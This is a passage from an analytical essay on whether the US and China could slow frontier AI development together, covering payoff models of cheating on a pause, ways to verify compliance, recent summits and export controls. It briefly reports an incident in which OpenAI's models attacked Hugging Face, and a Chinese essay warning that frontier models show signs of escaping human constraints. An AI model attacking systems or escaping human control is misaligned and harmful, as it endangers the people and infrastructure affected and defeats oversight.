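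The arithmetic supports him if the rules work. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that leads the government to halt frontier development for a year. The expected loss is about 36 days. Rules that halved the chance would save 18 days on average, while delaying development by three to six days under Alexander's estimates. They would break even if they lowered the chance by one or two percentage points.

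It is less clear that a small accident would cause such a reaction. Alexander suggested that a faulty AI might set off a panic merely by putting malicious code into software and bringing down a few websites. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July was about as serious as that. It helped persuade AI companies to call for a slower pace, but more than four months later Congress had still not passed a law restricting them. A more frightening accident could lead to much stricter regulation, as the one at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power even though it caused no direct deaths.

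The modest rules also have to prevent accidents. California's SB 53, which makes companies publish their safety plans, was already law when the July attack happened and did not stop it. Requiring outsiders to inspect the closed environments where companies test dangerous abilities would address that kind of failure more directly.

Rules can be useful after a disaster even if they fail to prevent it. Officials who already receive incident reports and have experts inside the companies could find out which models share the fault and stop only those. Without that information, they might have to choose between halting everything and doing nothing. A harsh response might still be justified, though, because a disaster might show that AI was more dangerous than the government had assumed.

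## Slowing down together with China

If China slowed down as much as the United States, the American lead would survive and both countries would have more time for safety work. But each would have a strong reason to cheat, and neither yet has reliable tools for checking what happens inside the other's data centres. The two governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has offered to slow down.

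### What a joint slowdown would change

If the American lead is seven months and both countries work at half speed for a year, each makes six months of progress and the lead stays at seven months. If America slowed down alone, the lead could fall to as little as one month.

If China slowed down equally, the break-even test would no longer include the 10 points of harm that the opponent of delay feared from a likelier Chinese victory. Even the opponent should then accept a one-year delay, because the expected 2-point fall in risk is larger than the 0.75 points lost from cures arriving later.

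A joint pause can also last longer. In Gan's main example, the leader can pause alone for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both countries pause for 36 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 2.3%. This again assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

### Why each country might cheat

Gan also models the choice between keeping such an agreement and secretly breaking it. Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Control of powerful AI is worth another 4, which goes to the country that gets ahead or is split equally if neither does. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and advancing lowers it by 0.8.

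If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The table gives one country's payoff in all four cases.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused than if both advanced. Gan chose these values for illustration, and a government that feared catastrophe more would gain less from cheating.

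The United States and China do not need to trust each other to slow down together. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint makes sense when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. An agreement would need shared warning signs and brakes that both sides could enforce.

### From banned uses to a full pause

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, has four levels:

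1. **Banned uses.** Countries would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI, such as developing biological weapons.
2. **Tests and standards.** They would test models for acute risks and might create a global standards body.
3. **A speed limit.** They would limit how fast AI could improve itself.
4. **A general slowdown.** They would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

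According to Kumari, Amodei would accept an agreement only if the parties could verify it well, or if cheating would not give a country an existential military advantage. A country that secretly skipped some tests would gain little, so the lower levels of agreement could work with imperfect checks. But secretly breaking a general slowdown could decide who builds the most powerful AI. Amodei considers a general slowdown much harder to achieve because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

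Older arms treaties also depended on what countries could verify. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha points out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's model for the speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Sinha objects that a satellite can count missiles but cannot measure how fast AI improves itself. Negotiators could instead limit what goes into AI research, such as compute, but Amodei concedes that developers might find ways around this.

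PauseAI wants to go straight to a binding treaty. The group asks governments to halt training of the most powerful general models until developers can show that the models are safe and the public has democratic control over them. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would enforce the halt. PauseAI argues that no company or country will stop alone, and that a treaty is feasible because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

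A halt would be easier to verify than a speed limit, because any large training run would break the rules, whereas under a speed limit inspectors would have to judge whether a run was too fast. But governments would give up the most under a halt, so they would also have the most to gain by cheating. Agreeing on the lower levels first would let both sides practise inspections while less was at stake.

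### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could verify the existence of equipment much more easily than its use.

| What they would check | How | Likely reliability | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | High | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Number and location of chips | Makers' records, counts, location signals | Good for new chips | Smuggled chips, undeclared Chinese production |
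| Training runs | Computer logs, monitoring devices, resident experts | Unproven | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Research methods | Interviews, whistle-blowers | Low | Ideas that stay within a small team |

A 1 GW data centre uses so much electricity that it is very hard to hide. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses hard to distinguish even from inside, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers.

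*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheater who got past one would still face the others. The layers include security features in the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and programmes for whistle-blowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. It suggests that physical inspections could often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Such inspections would require China and the United States to admit each other's experts to some of their most secret facilities.

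Better training methods are the hardest thing to control, because people can share them without leaving any trace that a satellite could detect. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a hidden site would need only an eighth as many chips to train an equally capable model. An agreement would therefore have to lower its compute limits over time or restrict research.

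The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" combines several of these checks. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips, all training takes place in audited data centres, and researchers work openly. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification now, so the tools will be ready if leaders decide they need an agreement.

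### An agreement with a time limit

A pause like the one in Plan A might become harder to keep each month. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it started cheating on the first day. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would overtake faster if it started cheating later. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

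Two conditions determine how long the agreement can last:

- **Monitoring must deter cheating.** With the payoffs above, this requires at least a 32% chance that the other country finds out in time and restarts its own work. A cheat then has a 68% chance of getting 3.2 and a 32% chance of getting 1.0, which averages 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.
- **Monitoring must be worth its cost.** Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race (2.5 − 1.0), so it will not pay more than that. As a breach gets quicker, inspectors have less time to find it and monitoring has to be more intensive.

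At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, both conditions hold only while a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to get ahead. That stops being true in month 18.9 of the pause. Other assumptions change the date a great deal:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
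| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Compute growth causes the deadline, so an agreement that also limited the purchase of new chips should last longer. Cheaper inspections would help about as much as anything else in the table, which is a reason to spend money on them before negotiations begin.

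The exact dates mean little, because they depend on invented values for survival and control. Deterrence offers weak protection in the model, since a breach would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a leader that failed to notice the breach and restarted on schedule would still finish first, so cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its brief advantage.

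Extreme danger can even undermine an agreement. If a renewed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even if it catches the follower cheating. The follower can predict this, so monitoring no longer deters it from cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat to restart more believable. In this version, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

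### Three summits and a hotline

Washington and Beijing already have one modest agreement on military AI. In November 2024 they agreed not to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) recalls. Trump and Xi Jinping then met three times in 2026:

- **Beijing, May.** They created joint boards on trade and investment.
- **Washington, September.** They set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which promised the next exchange by November.
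- **Shenzhen, November.** They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This is Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

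None of these agreements limits AI development. On the day of the Washington meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) also reports that a Chinese government spokesperson called the proposal in Amodei's September essay unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. The newsletter writer Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but WVIA mentions only the spokesperson. Alberto also quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

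The Chinese leadership nevertheless says it takes loss of control seriously. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That month the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on governing AI globally, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

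The Qiushi essay is better evidence of Chinese concern than Xi's summit remarks. Party officials read the journal for guidance, whereas a remark to Trump about human control commits Xi to nothing and makes him look responsible. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Xi had gained more from the three summits than Trump had. Even officials who fear losing control of AI could still refuse to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

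China's rejection of Amodei's plan does not show that it would reject every agreement. Amodei proposed joint restraint alongside measures to widen the American lead, so Beijing had an obvious reason to object. A proposal with equal limits for both countries would be a better test of China's willingness to cooperate, but Washington has not made one. Rendall and colleagues think the United States should pursue safety both on its own and with China, and avoid provoking a race.

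The hotline might keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It would do much less to expose a secret project, because each government decides what to report.

### Does public alarm help American negotiators?

Public alarm in America could make an agreement easier to reach, because American promises would be more believable. Chinese officials suspect that pacing is a trick, and a law that visibly slowed American companies would be harder to dismiss than an essay by one company's chief executive. Voters could punish a later president who abandoned the deal. Journalists, whistle-blowers and embedded evaluators would also make it hard for American companies to cheat secretly.

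But alarm could also lead the United States to slow down without getting anything from China in return. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". If voters force American developers to slow down regardless of what China does, China has less reason to sign an agreement. It could narrow the gap without one, and would give up that gain if it agreed to slow down equally.

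In Gan's model, an agreement needs a credible American promise to pause and a credible threat to restart. Public alarm makes the promise more credible, but it might make the threat less credible, because voters who had fought for a pause might refuse to end it even if China broke the rules. YouGov's September survey suggests that many of them would then support a restart, since most respondents wanted to stay ahead of China.

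The form of restraint matters more than the amount of public alarm. Data-centre bans are poor bargaining chips because a county board cannot offer to lift one in exchange for Chinese inspections. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) observes that many supporters of a slowdown also have other reasons for wanting one, such as job losses. They may see no reason to wait for Beijing. A federal law could instead set modest safety rules for American developers at once and impose tighter speed limits only if China accepted the same ones. Public support would make this offer believable, and the United States would not have conceded everything in advance. The protesters who marched in San Francisco in July asked companies for a conditional pause of this kind.

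Events have not yet tested either claim. Public alarm was high when Trump and Xi met in September, but Trump was rejecting any slowdown, so China had no American restraint to reward or exploit. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without an agreement, because slower American progress would slow China too. If that is right, the United States would lose less by regulating alone than Leavy fears, and China would gain less by refusing to join.

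### Export controls and an agreement

Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls are meant to make room for a slower pace of development, but they are among Beijing's main grievances. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still asked for cooperation on AI safety that week, so the new rule had not ended the talks.

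Sinha argues in The New Indian Express that Amodei has the priorities wrong. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower stops trying to exploit the leader's pause when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Yet by Sinha's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents. More evidence about AI's dangers might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than further chip controls.

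The way Americans talk about China could also affect whether the two countries cooperate. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound. But he doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger", and he cites research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He would start from what both countries stand to lose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that competition over chips and models is holding back an international safety framework.

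Controls could still make an agreement more durable once both countries had signed it. Fist and colleagues think a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage the risks. Gan's results support the point about time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could overtake the leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would give the leader 1.3 more months to respond, and halving the speed of copying would give it 2.9 more. Better protection against distillation and theft might therefore stabilise a pause more than tighter limits on chips, and would probably offend Beijing less.

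Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than chips from Nvidia. Washington could try offering to relax the controls, selling advanced chips only to Chinese data centres that accept inspectors and location checks. China would get more compute, but both sides could see it. Beijing might refuse even this. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market.
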